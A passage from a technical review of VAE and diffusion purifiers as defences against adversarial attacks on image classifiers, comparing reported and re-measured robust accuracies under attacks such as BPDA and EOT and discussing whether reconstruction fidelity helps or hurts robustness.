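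The VAE and low-quality JPEG gave about equal accuracy, so learning to compress gave little advantage on these photographs. The advantage was much larger on MNIST, where accuracy at an attack size of 0.257 was 84.5% with the VAE and 50.5% with JPEG of quality 23. The VAE was also ahead on CIFAR-10, but accuracy at an attack size of 0.197 was only 23.3%, compared with 20.1% for JPEG.

The photograph results may overstate the VAE's performance, because Luo and Pfister took its training patches from the same 1,000 images they tested it on. All the attacks targeted only the classifier, so they don't show how well the VAE would defend against an attacker who knew about it.

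### Autoencoders from large image generators

Many large image generators produce a code, which an autoencoder's decoder turns into a picture. These autoencoders reproduce photographs far more precisely than the small VAEs in most purification studies. *Qwen-Image-VAE-2.0 Technical Report* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) compares several of them on 256 × 256-pixel ImageNet photographs, each with 196,608 colour values.

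| Autoencoder | Values in the code | PSNR (dB) | SSIM |
|---|---|---|---|
| HunyuanImage-3.0 | 8,192 | 31.08 | 0.866 |
| FLUX.1 | 16,384 | 32.84 | 0.916 |
| Qwen-Image | 16,384 | 33.42 | 0.916 |
| FLUX.2 | 32,768 | 34.34 | 0.936 |
| Qwen-Image-VAE-2.0 | 32,768 | 35.90 | 0.952 |

The Qwen-Image-VAE-2.0 team made these measurements itself, and scores vary between papers. For FLUX.1, *LoopVAE* (2026) reports nearly the same PSNR as the table, 32.80 dB, with an LPIPS of 0.044 and an rFID (the FID between reconstructions and originals) of 0.18. But for FLUX.2, *i1* (2026) cites 31.46 dB, almost 3 dB below the table's value. For the older Stable Diffusion autoencoder, *One Layer Is Enough* (2025) gives an rFID of 0.73, while *Enhancing Variational Autoencoders with Smooth Robust Latent Encoding* (2025) gives 3.71 on ImageNet.

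Accurate reconstruction limits how much of a perturbation a purifier can remove. A PSNR of 35.90 corresponds to a root-mean-square error of about 4.1 steps on the 8-bit scale. If the autoencoder reproduced an attacked image equally well, and the attack had changed every value by 8 steps, at least about half of the perturbation would remain in the output. At 4 steps, a common budget on ImageNet, the reconstruction error is as large as the perturbation, so the purifier could remove all of it. The limit also does not apply if the autoencoder reproduces attacked images less accurately than clean ones.

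The Qwen report attributes part of its model's precision to "Global Skip Connections". These presumably stay within the encoder or the decoder, since the decoder has only a code to work from during generation. If so, they would improve the flow of detail through the code without letting a perturbation bypass it.

Even among precise autoencoders, PSNR is a poor guide to whether important details survive. The same report tests how much text remains readable in reconstructed documents. The autoencoder of HunyuanImage-3.0 has a higher PSNR than that of the video generator Wan2.2 (22.66 against 21.67 dB) but preserves less text (0.775 against 0.831, where 1 means that recognition software reads the same characters as in the original). A classifier that depends on small strokes could also do better with the lower-PSNR reconstruction.

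There seem to be few, if any, published tests of these autoencoders in front of a classifier. Serez and colleagues tested pre-trained generators in that role, but they used StyleGAN2 and NVAE. *Purify Once, Edit Freely* (2026) does use the Stable Diffusion autoencoder, but its purpose is to remove the perturbations that people add to their pictures to stop others from editing them with AI. Its method, VAE-Trans, keeps the original decoder and modifies the encoder, on the idea that a perturbation made for one encoder may not work on another. Someone attacking a classifier could compute a new perturbation for the modified encoder.

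The encoders of image generators appear easy to attack. *Towards Robust Defense against Customization via Protective Perturbation Resistant to Diffusion-based Purification* (2025) found that attacks on Stable Diffusion became much less effective when they could not use gradients from the VAE encoder. Placing such an autoencoder in front of a classifier could therefore give an attacker who targets the full pipeline another weakness to exploit.

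Adversarial training of the encoder may reduce this weakness without making reconstructions worse. *Enhancing Variational Autoencoders with Smooth Robust Latent Encoding* describes fine-tuning the Stable Diffusion encoder on 100,000 images under PGD attacks at 8/255, with the decoder frozen. On clean ImageNet images, PSNR rose from 23.53 to 24.48 dB and rFID improved from 3.71 to 3.09, while LPIPS worsened slightly, from 0.15 to 0.16. The extra training may itself have improved the scores, so a fair comparison would need a second encoder fine-tuned on the same images without attacks.

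## Attacks that take the purifier into account

A VAE purifier and its classifier form one differentiable network. In a test by Matsumura and colleagues, an attack on the full pipeline reduced Defense-VAE's accuracy to 0.71%. Purifiers that search, round or sample are harder to attack, but several of them looked robust only until other researchers worked out how to estimate the gradient.

### Exact gradients

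Let v be the gradient of the classification loss with respect to R(x), the image that the classifier receives. The attacker can change only x, the image that enters the purifier, and needs the gradient there:

∇ₓ L(f(R(x)), y) = J(x)ᵀ v

Here J(x) is again the Jacobian of the whole reconstruction map. For a VAE, it is the decoder's Jacobian multiplied by the encoder's, and one backward pass through both computes J(x)ᵀv. A small perturbation of ℓ2 length c can raise the loss by about c‖J(x)ᵀv‖, so the purifier protects the classifier only to the extent that J(x)ᵀ shrinks v. In the linear example with s = 0.1, J kept 97.5% of any perturbation along the direction of greatest variance.

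In *MagNet and "Efficient Defenses Against Adversarial Attacks" are Not Robust*, Carlini and Wagner ran their usual attack on APE-GAN and the classifier together, using exact gradients, and succeeded every time. APE-GAN is a purifier that trains on FGSM examples, as Defense-VAE partly does, but with an adversarial loss. With the purifier in place, the average ℓ2 length of the perturbation rose from 2.04 to 2.17 on MNIST and from 0.43 to 0.72 on CIFAR-10.

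They also found that the attacked images were, on average, a distance of 4.3 from the originals before purification and 5.8 after it. Ordinary reconstruction error may account for part of the increase, but faint lines in the attacked digits also became more pronounced, so the purifier was amplifying the perturbation.

### Replacing a missing gradient

Defense-GAN takes 200 gradient steps before it returns an image. An attacker can in principle differentiate through all of them, but the gradient may vanish or explode on the way. A purifier that rounds its values has no useful gradient at all. Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, developed BPDA for such cases. In its simplest form, BPDA runs the real purifier on the forward pass and treats it as the identity on the backward pass:

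∇ₓ L(f(R(x)), y) ≈ v

The attacker still evaluates v at R(x), the purified image. The approximation is reasonable when R(x) is close to x, as a purifier is designed to ensure for clean images. Each gradient is slightly wrong, so the attack usually needs more steps. When Athalye and colleagues also used an approximation on the forward pass, attacks became much weaker or failed completely because they no longer used the purifier's real output.

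PixelDefend uses an autoregressive model to search for the most probable image near the input. Its developers reported 46% accuracy on CIFAR-10 for perturbations of up to about 8/255, and dismissed an attack on the full pipeline as too difficult and too computationally demanding. BPDA reduced the accuracy to 9%.

Defense-GAN held up better, partly because its search is imperfect. Athalye and colleagues first looked for a code z whose image G(z) was close to the original digit but got a different label. In principle, Defense-GAN offers no protection against this attack, because a perfect search would return G(z) unchanged and the classifier would mislabel it. The real search reproduces G(z) only roughly, and the attack often failed. BPDA succeeded on 45% of MNIST images, leaving 55% accuracy. *Purifying Adversarial Perturbation with Adversarially Trained Auto-encoders* reports lower accuracy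 for another copy of Defense-GAN under BPDA, with 44.0% against PGD at a budget of 0.3 and 36.5% against the Carlini-Wagner attack. Samangouei and colleagues had measured 98.8% accuracy against an attacker who supposedly knew everything about the defence.

### When the identity is a poor substitute

The identity stand-in assumes that the purifier passes every perturbation at full strength. If the purifier removes some directions and keeps others, most of the attacker's perturbation may lie in the directions it removes. In the linear example, the four directions have gains of 0.975, 0.9, 0.6 and 0. If v is 0.1 along each of the first three and 1 along the last, the classifier is most sensitive to the faintest direction, as ordinary classifiers often are.

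With an ℓ2 budget of 0.3, the identity attack puts nearly all the perturbation into the last direction, which the purifier removes, so the loss rises by only 0.007. An attacker with the exact gradient ignores that direction and raises the loss by 0.044, about six times as much. More steps wouldn't help the identity attack here, because a linear model has the same gradient everywhere.

Purifiers that search over many steps make the problem worse. Suppose that each step moves the image down the slope of some score E, such as the reconstruction error or the negative ELBO:

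xₖ₊₁ = xₖ − η∇E(xₖ)

Along a direction in which E has curvature h, one step of the search multiplies a small perturbation by 1 − ηh, and T steps multiply it by 1 − ηh to the power T. For ηh = 0.1, the factor is 0.59 after 5 steps and 0.03 after 32. If E curves downwards and ηh = −0.1, the factor is 1.6 after 5 steps and 21 after 32. An attacker who replaces the derivative of the search with the identity treats all these factors as 1, and so can't tell which directions the search shrinks and which it magnifies.

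*Evaluating the Adversarial Robustness of Adaptive Test-time Defenses* (Croce, Gowal and colleagues, 2022) describes two better ways to attack such searches. One is to use the exact gradient when it can be computed. A purifier called ADP adds noise to the image and then takes ten steps towards more probable images, using a network that estimates the slope of the log-density. Its developers had attacked it with identity BPDA and reported 69.71% accuracy on CIFAR-10 at 8/255. Each purification step is an ordinary forward pass through a network, so Croce and colleagues differentiated through all ten and averaged over 200 runs. Ten attack steps lowered accuracy to 33.7%.

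For SOAP, a purifier that makes the classifier's outputs agree on two altered copies of the image, they kept BPDA but used the images from the middle of the search as well as the final one:

gradient ≈ average over k of ∇L(f(xₖ), y)

This attack pushes the whole path of the purifier's search towards a wrong label. After 1,000 steps, SOAP's accuracy was 3.7%. Its developers had reported 51.02%, but on FGSM examples made against the classifier alone.

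Croce and colleagues tested nine defences that adapt at test time, seven of which purify the input. The table gives their results for five purifiers on CIFAR-10 at 8/255, in per cent. "Cost" is the time needed to classify an image, relative to the classifier alone.

| Purifier | What it optimises | Cost | Accuracy reported | Accuracy re-measured | Classifier alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SOAP | Agreement between two altered copies | 518× | 51.02 | 3.7 | 0.0 |
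| ADP | Probability of the image | 176× | 69.71 | 33.7 | 0.0 |
| Contrastive purifier | Similarity of altered copies, compared with other images | 407× | 63.83 | 58.4 | 59.4 |
| AID-Purifier | Score from a detector of attacks | 40× | 52.65 | 43.8 | 49.3 |
| Anti-adversary | Classifier's confidence in its first answer | 8× | 79.2 | 66.6 | 66.6 |

The last three purifiers protect adversarially trained classifiers. None of them improved on the classifier alone under the strongest attack, and two made it slightly worse. SOAP and ADP added some robustness to ordinary classifiers, but adversarial training provides more and requires only a small fraction of the computation per image when the classifier is used.

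Some of the overestimates came from the way researchers transferred attacks from the classifier to the full defence. By default, AutoAttack returns the original image when it fails to fool the classifier, so if the classifier is already robust, most of the images that reach the purifier are clean. With the contrastive purifier, accuracy was 67.0% on AutoAttack examples made on the classifier and 63.9% on PGD examples that kept the failed perturbations. AutoAttack also stops once it causes an error, without trying to increase the classifier's confidence in the wrong label, so a slight change to the image may be enough for a purifier to restore the right one.

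The method of Yang and colleagues searches for a higher ELBO by moving the pixels by the sign of the gradient at each update. The sign function has a slope of zero almost everywhere, so apart from the effects of clipping, differentiating exactly through the search gives the same gradient as treating the search as the identity function. A stronger test would have to replace the sign with a smooth function on the backward pass, or average over intermediate images as in the attack on SOAP. Until someone runs such a test, their BPDA accuracies are best read as upper limits on the method's robust accuracy.

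### Averaging over random codes

A VAE that samples its code gives the attacker a different gradient on every run. EOT averages k of them:

∇ₓ E[L(f(R(x)), y)] ≈ (1/k) Σ Jᵢ(x)ᵀ vᵢ

where i numbers the runs and each run draws its own noise. Gradients already pass through a VAE's sampling step, so the attacker needs no stand-in.

PGD uses only the sign of each entry in the gradient, and averaging a few runs can be enough to get most signs right. Suppose the noise in one entry is Gaussian, with a standard deviation twice the entry's mean. A single run then gives the wrong sign about 31% of the time. Averaging 16 runs cuts the noise to a quarter and gives the wrong sign about 2% of the time.

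Researchers who proposed a defence that randomly resizes and pads images had called it computationally impossible for an attack to consider all the random choices. Athalye and colleagues used EOT to reduce the defence's accuracy on ImageNet from 32.8% to 0.0%, counting an attack as successful only if it worked in all ten runs. EOT's averaging takes little compute for a single-pass VAE. An attack with 200 steps and 20 runs per step takes 4,000 forward and backward passes per image, but each pass involves only two small networks and the classifier. With a diffusion purifier, every run already takes many passes, so researchers often test fewer images or use fewer runs.

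### Keeping the reconstruction error low

Some defences react to reconstruction error. MagNet rejects inputs that its autoencoders reproduce badly, and several test-time searches change an image until its reconstruction error is low. An attacker can include the error in the objective:

maximise L(f(R(x + δ)), y) − λ · max(‖R(x + δ) − (x + δ)‖ − τ, 0)

The second term penalizes reconstruction errors above the detector's threshold τ. Below the threshold it is zero, so the attacker can concentrate on the label. An image with a very low reconstruction error passes through the purifier almost unchanged, so the attacker looks for such an image that the classifier gets wrong. This is similar to the attack that searched for an image on Defense-GAN's manifold. A single-pass VAE without a detector never uses the reconstruction error, so an attacker gains nothing by keeping it low.

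Carlini and Wagner broke MagNet with a version of this objective, although they didn't use the defender's autoencoders. They trained 32 of their own and looked for one small perturbation that worked against all of them:

minimise ‖δ‖² + c · (classification penalties) + d · (detection penalties)

The attackers summed each penalty over all of their own autoencoders. They set their detectors to reject 1% of clean images, ten times the rate of the defender's detectors, to allow for differences between the two sets. They also required the wrong class to win by a fixed margin. The perturbations then transferred to the defender's autoencoders in 99% of cases on MNIST and 100% on CIFAR-10. Compared with attacks on an undefended classifier, the average length of the perturbations rose from 1.64 to 2.25 on MNIST and from 0.30 to 0.45 on CIFAR-10.

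Meng and Chen proposed picking an autoencoder at random because their attacks rarely transferred from one autoencoder to another, but each of those attacks targeted only one autoencoder. A perturbation that fools 32 autoencoders probably relies on features that all such autoencoders share, so keeping the weights secret gives little protection if the attacker can train similar models.

A recent experiment gave the opposite result. Dou, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *AMRM-Pure*, tested a joint objective on a purifier that minimises reconstruction error by changing the pixels, much like the search of Yang and colleagues. Their purifier isn't a VAE. One version uses a masked autoencoder, a network that hides some patches of an image and predicts them from the visible ones. The other uses MaskDiT, a diffusion model that also trains on partly hidden images. Neither has a KL term that limits the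 information in a small code. The attacker minimised

(1 − α) · reconstruction loss − α · classification loss

With α = 0.1, the reconstruction loss stayed at 0.04, but the classification loss reached only 0.19. Raising α to 0.9 increased the classification loss to about 4.4 and the reconstruction loss to 0.19, yet the MaskDiT version still kept 87.24% accuracy. Dou and colleagues conclude that raising the classification loss conflicts with keeping the reconstruction loss low, and that the joint attack is weaker than a standard attack with full gradients.

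The conclusion may hold for their particular attack, but the figures suggest that the attack was poor. As α approaches 1, the objective becomes the ordinary classification loss. Yet accuracy was still 87.24% at α = 0.9, while their full-gradient attack on the same purifier lowered it to 50.57%. The attacker may have computed the classification loss without the purification steps, which would make the attack partly a classifier-only one. The weighted sum is also less suitable than Carlini and Wagner's objective, because it keeps rewarding a lower reconstruction loss after the image already looks normal.

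### Training the purifier against full-pipeline attacks

If an attacker can differentiate through the purifier, a defender can do so during training. Hebi Li and colleagues took this approach in *Purifying Adversarial Perturbation with Adversarially Trained Auto-encoders*. They left the classifier fixed and trained a plain autoencoder, AdvAE, to minimise

average of [max over δ of L(f(R(x + δ)), y) + λ · D(R(x), x)]

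The first term is the adversarial training loss of Mądry and colleagues, minimized over the purifier's weights instead of the classifier's. PGD computes a new attack on the full pipeline at every training step, whereas Defense-VAE trains on a fixed set of attacks. The second term uses D, a measure of the difference between two images, to keep reconstructions of clean images close to the originals.

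The table gives percentage accuracy on 1,000 MNIST images when the attacker knows both the purifier and the classifier. HGD is a denoiser trained on attacked images but not on attacks against itself. The ℓ∞ budget for FGSM and PGD is 0.3.

| Attack | AdvAE | HGD | Adversarially trained classifier |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 99.1 | 98.3 | 99.5 |
| FGSM | 96.9 | 57.1 | 98.0 |
| PGD | 94.8 | 1.3 | 97.2 |
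| Carlini-Wagner | 82.7 | 0.0 | 93.0 |

AdvAE is far more robust than HGD, probably mainly because its training attacks adapt to the purifier. It is weaker than the adversarially trained classifier, by 2.4 points under PGD and 10.3 under Carlini-Wagner. However, Hebi Li and colleagues report that the same autoencoder also protects other classifiers well without retraining. Training and testing both used 40-step PGD attacks, so a longer PGD attack with restarts might lower AdvAE's accuracy.

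The MNIST autoencoder was trained with λ = 0, so nothing in the loss required its output to resemble the input. It only had to produce images that the classifier labelled correctly, so in that sense it acted as extra layers of the classifier. The CIFAR-10 autoencoder used λ = 1 and had skip connections from encoder to decoder, because a narrow code blurred the images and lowered clean accuracy. The same training method would also work with a VAE, but the encoder would then have to learn robust features and satisfy the KL term at the same time.

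Dou and colleagues fine-tuned their purifiers in a similar way. They generated adversarial images against the purifier and classifier together, then trained the purifier so that the classifier would label those images correctly. On CIFAR-10, the fine-tuning raised the MaskDiT version's accuracy under full-gradient PGD from 50.57% to 62.13% and its clean accuracy from 92.03% to 93.11%.

### Diffusion purifiers and adversarial training

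Most recent work on purification uses diffusion models. DiffPure, the best-known example, adds noise to an image and then removes it in many small steps. ADBM and ADDT, both from 2025, fine-tune the diffusion model to resist attacks. The table gives the CIFAR-10 accuracies that Dou and colleagues list, in per cent, at an ℓ∞ budget of 8/255. The attack on the purifiers is PGD with 200 steps and 20 EOT runs per step. The adversarially trained classifier is the best of three in their comparison, all trained with a million extra images.

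| Defence | Clean | Attacked | Attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| DiffPure | 92.50 | 42.20 | PGD with EOT |
| ADBM | 91.90 | 47.70 | PGD with EOT |
| DiffPure with ADDT | 89.94 | 55.76 | PGD with EOT |
| AMRM-Pure, masked autoencoder | 88.57 | 40.53 | PGD with EOT |
| AMRM-Pure, MaskDiT | 92.03 | 50.57 | PGD with EOT |
| AMRM-Pure, MaskDiT, fine-tuned | 93.11 | 62.13 | PGD with EOT |
| Adversarial training | 91.12 | 63.35 | AutoAttack |

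DiffPure and ADBM protect a larger classifier than the other defences in the table, so small differences in accuracy are weak evidence of which defence is better. Dou and colleagues tested 512 images, so accuracies near 60% also have a standard error of about two percentage points.

They claim that their best purifier beats adversarial training, with 75.83% against 63.35%. Both figures come from AutoAttack, which they say overestimates the robustness of diffusion models. Under PGD with EOT, the purifier's accuracy is 62.13%, slightly below the 63.35% for adversarial training. AutoAttack is a suitable test for the adversarially trained classifiers, which do the same computation on every input and don't mask their gradients. On SVHN, the purifier scores 66.12% under AutoAttack and 55.90% under PGD with EOT, compared with 61.85% for the same adversarial training method. On CIFAR-100, it scores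 40.13% under AutoAttack and 29.91% under PGD with EOT, compared with 35.65% for adversarial training. The purifier has higher clean accuracy on all three datasets, but it takes almost a second to purify a CIFAR-10 image.

RobustBench, a public ranking of robust classifiers, avoids unequal tests of this kind by excluding defences that randomise their output, optimise at test time or have zero gradients. These rules exclude a VAE that samples its code and the search used by Yang and colleagues, but a VAE that decodes its mean code in one pass could be ranked alongside adversarially trained classifiers. Yang and colleagues also cite 70.69% on CIFAR-10 for another adversarially trained network, which is higher than the adversarial training results in the table.

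The choice of gradient matters at least as much for diffusion purifiers as it did for ADP. With identity BPDA and EOT, Dou and colleagues measured 78.53% for DiffPure and 78.89% for AMRM-Pure with the masked autoencoder, nearly twice the figures in the table. The two tests of DiffPure used different classifiers, but that can hardly explain a 36-point gap. The gap for AMRM-Pure is harder to interpret. Its search moves by the sign of the gradient, so exact gradients and the identity approximation should nearly agree, unless the exact version smoothed the sign or the two attacks differed in some other way.

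Hoang and colleagues reprint the same 42.2% for DiffPure as the result of a BPDA attack, but it more likely came from exact gradients, given how much weaker the identity attack was. Their own results for PurSAMERE come from identity BPDA, so they aren't comparable with the exact-gradient results in the table.

Diffusion purifiers also depend on noise that the attacker can't predict. An EOT attacker knows how the purifier draws its noise but not the actual draws. Hoang and colleagues cite tests in which four diffusion purifiers kept only 4.98% to 39.16% accuracy when the attacker also knew the draws. Few real attackers would have this information, but the results suggest that much of the protection comes from the noise rather than from removing perturbations. A VAE that decodes its mean has no hidden noise, so an exact-gradient attack already uses full knowledge of the purifier.

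DiffPure kept 30.15% accuracy on ImageNet at a perturbation budget of 4/255, and the best version of AMRM-Pure kept 36.87%. The closest results for VAE-like purifiers come from Räber and colleagues, whose most realistic codec kept 19.22% accuracy under a 400-step attack with a different classifier.

### VAE purifiers that still need a full-pipeline test

There is little evidence on how well VAE purifiers withstand attacks that take them into account. In the independent test by Matsumura and colleagues, Defense-VAE did far worse than any purifier in the CIFAR-10 comparison.

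Athalye and colleagues list signs that an attack is too weak, including a black-box attack doing more damage than a white-box one. Defense-VAE showed this sign in Li and Ji's Fashion-MNIST tests. Masked gradients needn't be the cause, since a "white-box" attacker who leaves out the purifier lacks the most important information about the defence.

Independent tests that attack the purifier and classifier together are hard to find for PuVAE and for Yang and colleagues' method. The published figures for both come from the developers' own attacks, and PuVAE's developers, Hwang and colleagues, seem to have attacked only the classifier.

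PuVAE would not be difficult to attack. Its choice of the closest candidate has no useful gradient, but every candidate does. An attacker could pick a wrong class t and maximise

‖x̂ − R_y(x̂)‖ − ‖x̂ − R_t(x̂)‖

where x̂ is the attacked input, and R_y and R_t are the reconstructions for the true class y and the wrong class t. Once this difference is positive, PuVAE no longer chooses the true class's candidate. The attacker can repeat the search for all nine wrong classes and doesn't need access to the classifier, which will usually label the chosen reconstruction as PuVAE intended.

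## Does better reconstruction help or hurt robustness?

The literature contains two opposing arguments about how faithfully a VAE purifier should reproduce an image. One is that a purifier that preserves detail also preserves attacks. The other, which Yang and colleagues state as a theorem, is that a smaller reconstruction error allows a larger robustness guarantee. Both arguments are sound, but the first concerns errors on attacked images and the second concerns errors on clean ones.

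### The argument that fidelity hurts

A code that can preserve every detail of an image can also preserve an adversarial perturbation, since the perturbation is part of that detail. Suppose a purifier reproduces every image, attacked or not, to within an ℓ2 distance e. If the classifier mislabels every image within e of the attacked image x + δ, it also mislabels the purifier's output, and the attack succeeds.

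If the classifier's decision boundary lies at a distance b from x and is nearly flat there, the attacker needs a perturbation of length b + e instead of b. Carlini and Wagner's perturbations against an undefended CIFAR-10 classifier had an average length of 0.43. With e = 0.5, a length of 0.93 would be enough, which is within the 1.74 that a budget of 8/255 allows.

An error of 0.5 on a CIFAR-10 image corresponds to a PSNR of about 41 dB, which is very high for a VAE. At 30 dB, e is about 1.75, roughly equal to the length of the largest perturbation in the budget. It then no longer follows that any of the perturbation must survive, though a blurry purifier may still let attacks through.

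### The argument that fidelity helps

Yang and colleagues' theorem concerns the kind of purifier they built, which searches for a correction to the pixels and then classifies the code. It refers to an ideal classifier that labels images as a person would. Suppose this classifier still labels x correctly after any change of size up to t, and the VAE reproduces the clean image x with an error k no larger than t. Then some purifier gives the right label under every attack of size up to

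(t − k)/2

The proof applies the triangle inequality:

1. The attacker adds a perturbation δ of size at most (t − k)/2.
2. The defender looks for a correction ε, also of size at most (t − k)/2, such that the VAE reproduces x + δ + ε with an error of at most k. At least one exists, because ε = −δ restores x.
3. The corrected image is at most t − k from x. Its reconstruction is at most k from the corrected image, and so at most t from x.
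4. The ideal classifier therefore labels the reconstruction correctly. The classifier that reads the code agrees with it by assumption, so it also gives the right label.

The defender doesn't need to recover δ, since any correction that satisfies step 2 will do.

For MNIST, Yang and colleagues assume that people still recognise a digit after any change of up to t = 85/255 per pixel. With k = 25/255, the guarantee covers attacks of up to 30/255. Perfect reconstruction would extend it to only 42.5/255, half of t, because the correction can also change what the image shows. At k = t, the guarantee covers no attacks.

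A lemma in the same paper shows why reconstruction error is useful to the defender. Any attack within the guaranteed size that fools the uncorrected classifier must produce a reconstruction error above (t + k)/2. In the example, this threshold is 55/255, while the clean image's error is 25/255. The difference of 30/255 equals the guaranteed attack size and is error that the search can reduce.

### What the theorem assumes

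The theorem's most demanding premise is that the code classifier gives each code the same label that the ideal classifier gives the decoded image. A purifier that copies its input exactly has k = 0, the best possible value. Because its decoded image is the input itself, the premise requires the code classifier to label every input as a person would, which would already solve the problem of adversarial examples. Fidelity alone therefore creates no robustness, and the theorem shows only that better fidelity extends the guarantee if the two classifiers' labels already match on decoded images.

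Yang and colleagues' experiments fit this interpretation. The same search protected their VAE far better than it protected a plain autoencoder, in which the decoder's output for a code need not be consistent with the classifier's label for it.

The theorem also assumes that the defender finds a suitable correction. Gradient descent may not find one, and the right limit on the correction depends on t and k, neither of which the defender knows for an attacked image.

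Under an ℓ∞ budget, k depends only on the worst pixel. If an MNIST reconstruction is perfect except for one pixel that is off by 0.4, its PSNR is about 37 dB, but k is 102/255 and the guarantee is zero. If every pixel is off by 25/255, the PSNR is only about 20 dB, but the guarantee is 30/255. VAEs often misplace the edge of a pen stroke slightly, which can change a pixel by much more than 85/255, so the theorem probably guarantees nothing for many reconstructed digits. A purifier may still be robust for these digits, because the theorem's condition is sufficient but not necessary.

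Yang and colleagues support the theorem by pointing out that their method is more robust on SVHN than on CIFAR-10, which they attribute to smaller reconstruction errors on SVHN. The gap under BPDA is about 17 points. SVHN doesn't seem easier to defend in general, since the adversarially trained networks in their comparison score 61% to 62% on SVHN and up to 70.69% on CIFAR-10. But those networks differ in size and training data, and the two datasets differ in other ways besides how well a VAE can reconstruct them.

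### When one error can fall without the other rising

Clean reconstruction error and sensitivity together limit how far the output for an attacked image can lie from the clean image. Reducing one conflicts directly with reducing the other only when the attacked image is itself a plausible clean image. If x + δ is a plausible handwritten digit, a purifier that reproduces both x and x + δ to within e must keep their reconstructions at least ‖δ‖ − 2e apart. If x + δ has a faint noise pattern that never appears in clean images, reconstructing clean images accurately doesn't determine what R(x + δ) should be.

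Suppose a purifier stores many clean images and returns the one closest to its input. For a stored image, the clean error is zero, and so is the sensitivity to any perturbation shorter than half the distance to the nearest other stored image. For a new photograph, the clean error is the distance to its closest match, which is usually large. Storing more images reduces this error but brings the stored images closer together, so a shorter perturbation can change the match. Fidelity improves without reducing robustness until the stored images are so close that a perturbation within the attacker's budget can change the match.

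In the linear model, completely removing perturbations along a direction increases the squared clean error by the variance of clean images along that direction. The increase is therefore small where clean images vary little and zero where they don't vary at all.

Yuezhang and Wei (2025), in *Demystifying Adversarial Robustness in Diffusion Models*, found that diffusion purifiers on CIFAR-10 moved attacked images further from the originals but reduced the differences between perturbed copies of the same image. PGD at 8/255 moved images an average ℓ2 distance of 1.08 from the originals. After purification with the standard sampling method, they were more than three times as far away, at 3.64, and SSIM with the original had fallen from 0.965 to 0.796. Yuezhang and Wei then fixed the purifier's random noise and purified many perturbed copies of an image. The copies' average distance from their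 centre fell by about three quarters, from 1.004 to 0.241.

When the noise was fixed, this contraction predicted how much accuracy the purifier added. According to Yuezhang and Wei's analysis, contraction mainly affects perturbations that lead off the manifold and largely preserves those along it, in line with the bound above. A purifier that contracts perturbations on average may still amplify them in some directions, and a VAE may contract its inputs less. But a purifier with a large reconstruction error can still be useful.

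### Clean accuracy as a ceiling

An attacker who may change an image by up to ε may also leave it unchanged. If the classifier mislabels the clean reconstruction, the attacker has already succeeded. Robust accuracy therefore can't exceed clean accuracy through the same purifier:

robust accuracy = clean accuracy × share of correctly labelled images that withstand the attack

For a randomised purifier, the rule applies to accuracy averaged over the purifier's noise. A measured score can still exceed the ceiling if the test always perturbs the input, particularly if the perturbation reveals the true label.

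This ceiling is a strong reason to care about fidelity. Matsumura and colleagues measured 67.47% clean accuracy for Defense-VAE on CIFAR-10. With the same clean reconstructions and classifier, robust accuracy could not have been higher than that, even if perturbations had no effect on the encoder. A blurrier purifier might resist attacks better, but the blur would lower the ceiling further. How much accuracy is lost depends on the task. For example, blur that hides a person's identity may leave enough information to tell male from female faces. Retraining the classifier on reconstructions can raise the ceiling without changing the purifier.

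The formula can also separate two effects in Räber and colleagues' test of the MRIC codec. At a budget of 4/255, higher realism raised clean accuracy from 52.80% to 63.06% and robust accuracy from 26.68% to 39.00%. The share of correctly labelled images that withstood the attack rose from 50.5% to 61.8%. If that share had stayed the same, robust accuracy would have been 31.9%, so about 5 of the 12 points gained came from higher clean accuracy and the other 7 from the larger share withstanding the attack.

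### Equal fidelity with different amounts of protection

Yu and colleagues compared purifiers at similar PSNR, but on "unlearnable" training images, and judged each purifier by the accuracy of a classifier trained on its output. Part of this work compared their rate-constrained VAE with plain autoencoders, whose bottleneck they varied by making the layers wider or narrower.

They used three kinds of perturbation. EM makes the training images so easy to fit that a network learns little from their content. REM is designed to work even against adversarial training. LSP adds smooth blocks of colour that are the same for every image of a class. At similar PSNR, classifiers trained on the VAE's output were more accurate for REM and LSP than those trained on the autoencoders' output, and about equally accurate for EM. The KL term thus seems to remove some perturbations that a narrow network preserves,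 although changing the width of the autoencoders also changed how many parameters they had.

Their tests of JPEG show that PSNR can be misleading. The table gives the percentage accuracy of classifiers trained on purified images for LSP, for another perturbation called AR, and on average across eight kinds of perturbation. D-VAE is Yu and colleagues' full method, which adds a second decoder to estimate the perturbation and subtracts the estimate from the image.

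| Purifier | PSNR (dB) | LSP | AR | Average of eight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| JPEG, quality 10 | 22 | 79.91 | 84.97 | 82.64 |
| JPEG, quality 30 | 25 | 42.11 | 89.17 | 74.71 |
| JPEG, quality 50 | 27 | 33.99 | 86.11 | 67.33 |
| JPEG, quality 70 | 28 | 29.19 | 80.01 | 56.42 |
| D-VAE | 28 | 91.20 | 91.77 | 90.02 |

PSNR alone doesn't determine robustness, since D-VAE has the same PSNR as JPEG at quality 70 but is almost 34 points more accurate. Within JPEG, the averages suggest that fidelity hurts, with accuracy falling by 26 points as PSNR rises from 22 to 28 dB. The AR results, however, peak at quality 30, where JPEG removes enough of the perturbation and preserves more of the image than at quality 10.

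Yu and colleagues also varied D-VAE's KL target on clean and perturbed data. Below a target of 1.0, accuracy was nearly the same on both. The perturbations had almost no effect in that range, so further compression could only destroy useful detail.

These perturbations are designed to mislead a network during training and are fixed before the VAE is trained, whereas a full-pipeline attacker adapts each perturbation at test time to a finished purifier and classifier. D-VAE also uses the class labels of the training images, which a purifier doesn't have at test time. The results show that two purifiers with equal PSNR can remove very different amounts of a perturbation, but not that a VAE would resist an attacker who adapts to it.

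### Fidelity and accuracy among diffusion purifiers

Huang, Alsinglawi and Al-qudah (2025), in *DBLP*, report both image quality and robust accuracy. DBLP encodes an image with an autoencoder, denoises the code in a few steps and decodes the result. It also uses an edge map to preserve the image's structure. The table compares DBLP with DiffPure and with OSCP, another fast diffusion purifier, on ImageNet with a ResNet-50 classifier. The attack is 100 steps of PGD at 4/255. Quality scores compare purified images with clean originals, and accuracies are in per cent.

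| Purifier | PSNR (dB) | SSIM | LPIPS | Clean accuracy | Attacked accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DiffPure | 24.11 | 0.7155 | 0.2616 | 68.22 | 42.88 |
| OSCP | 24.13 | 0.7343 | 0.2370 | 77.63 | 73.89 |
| DBLP | 26.03 | 0.7655 | 0.1012 | 78.2 | 75.6 |

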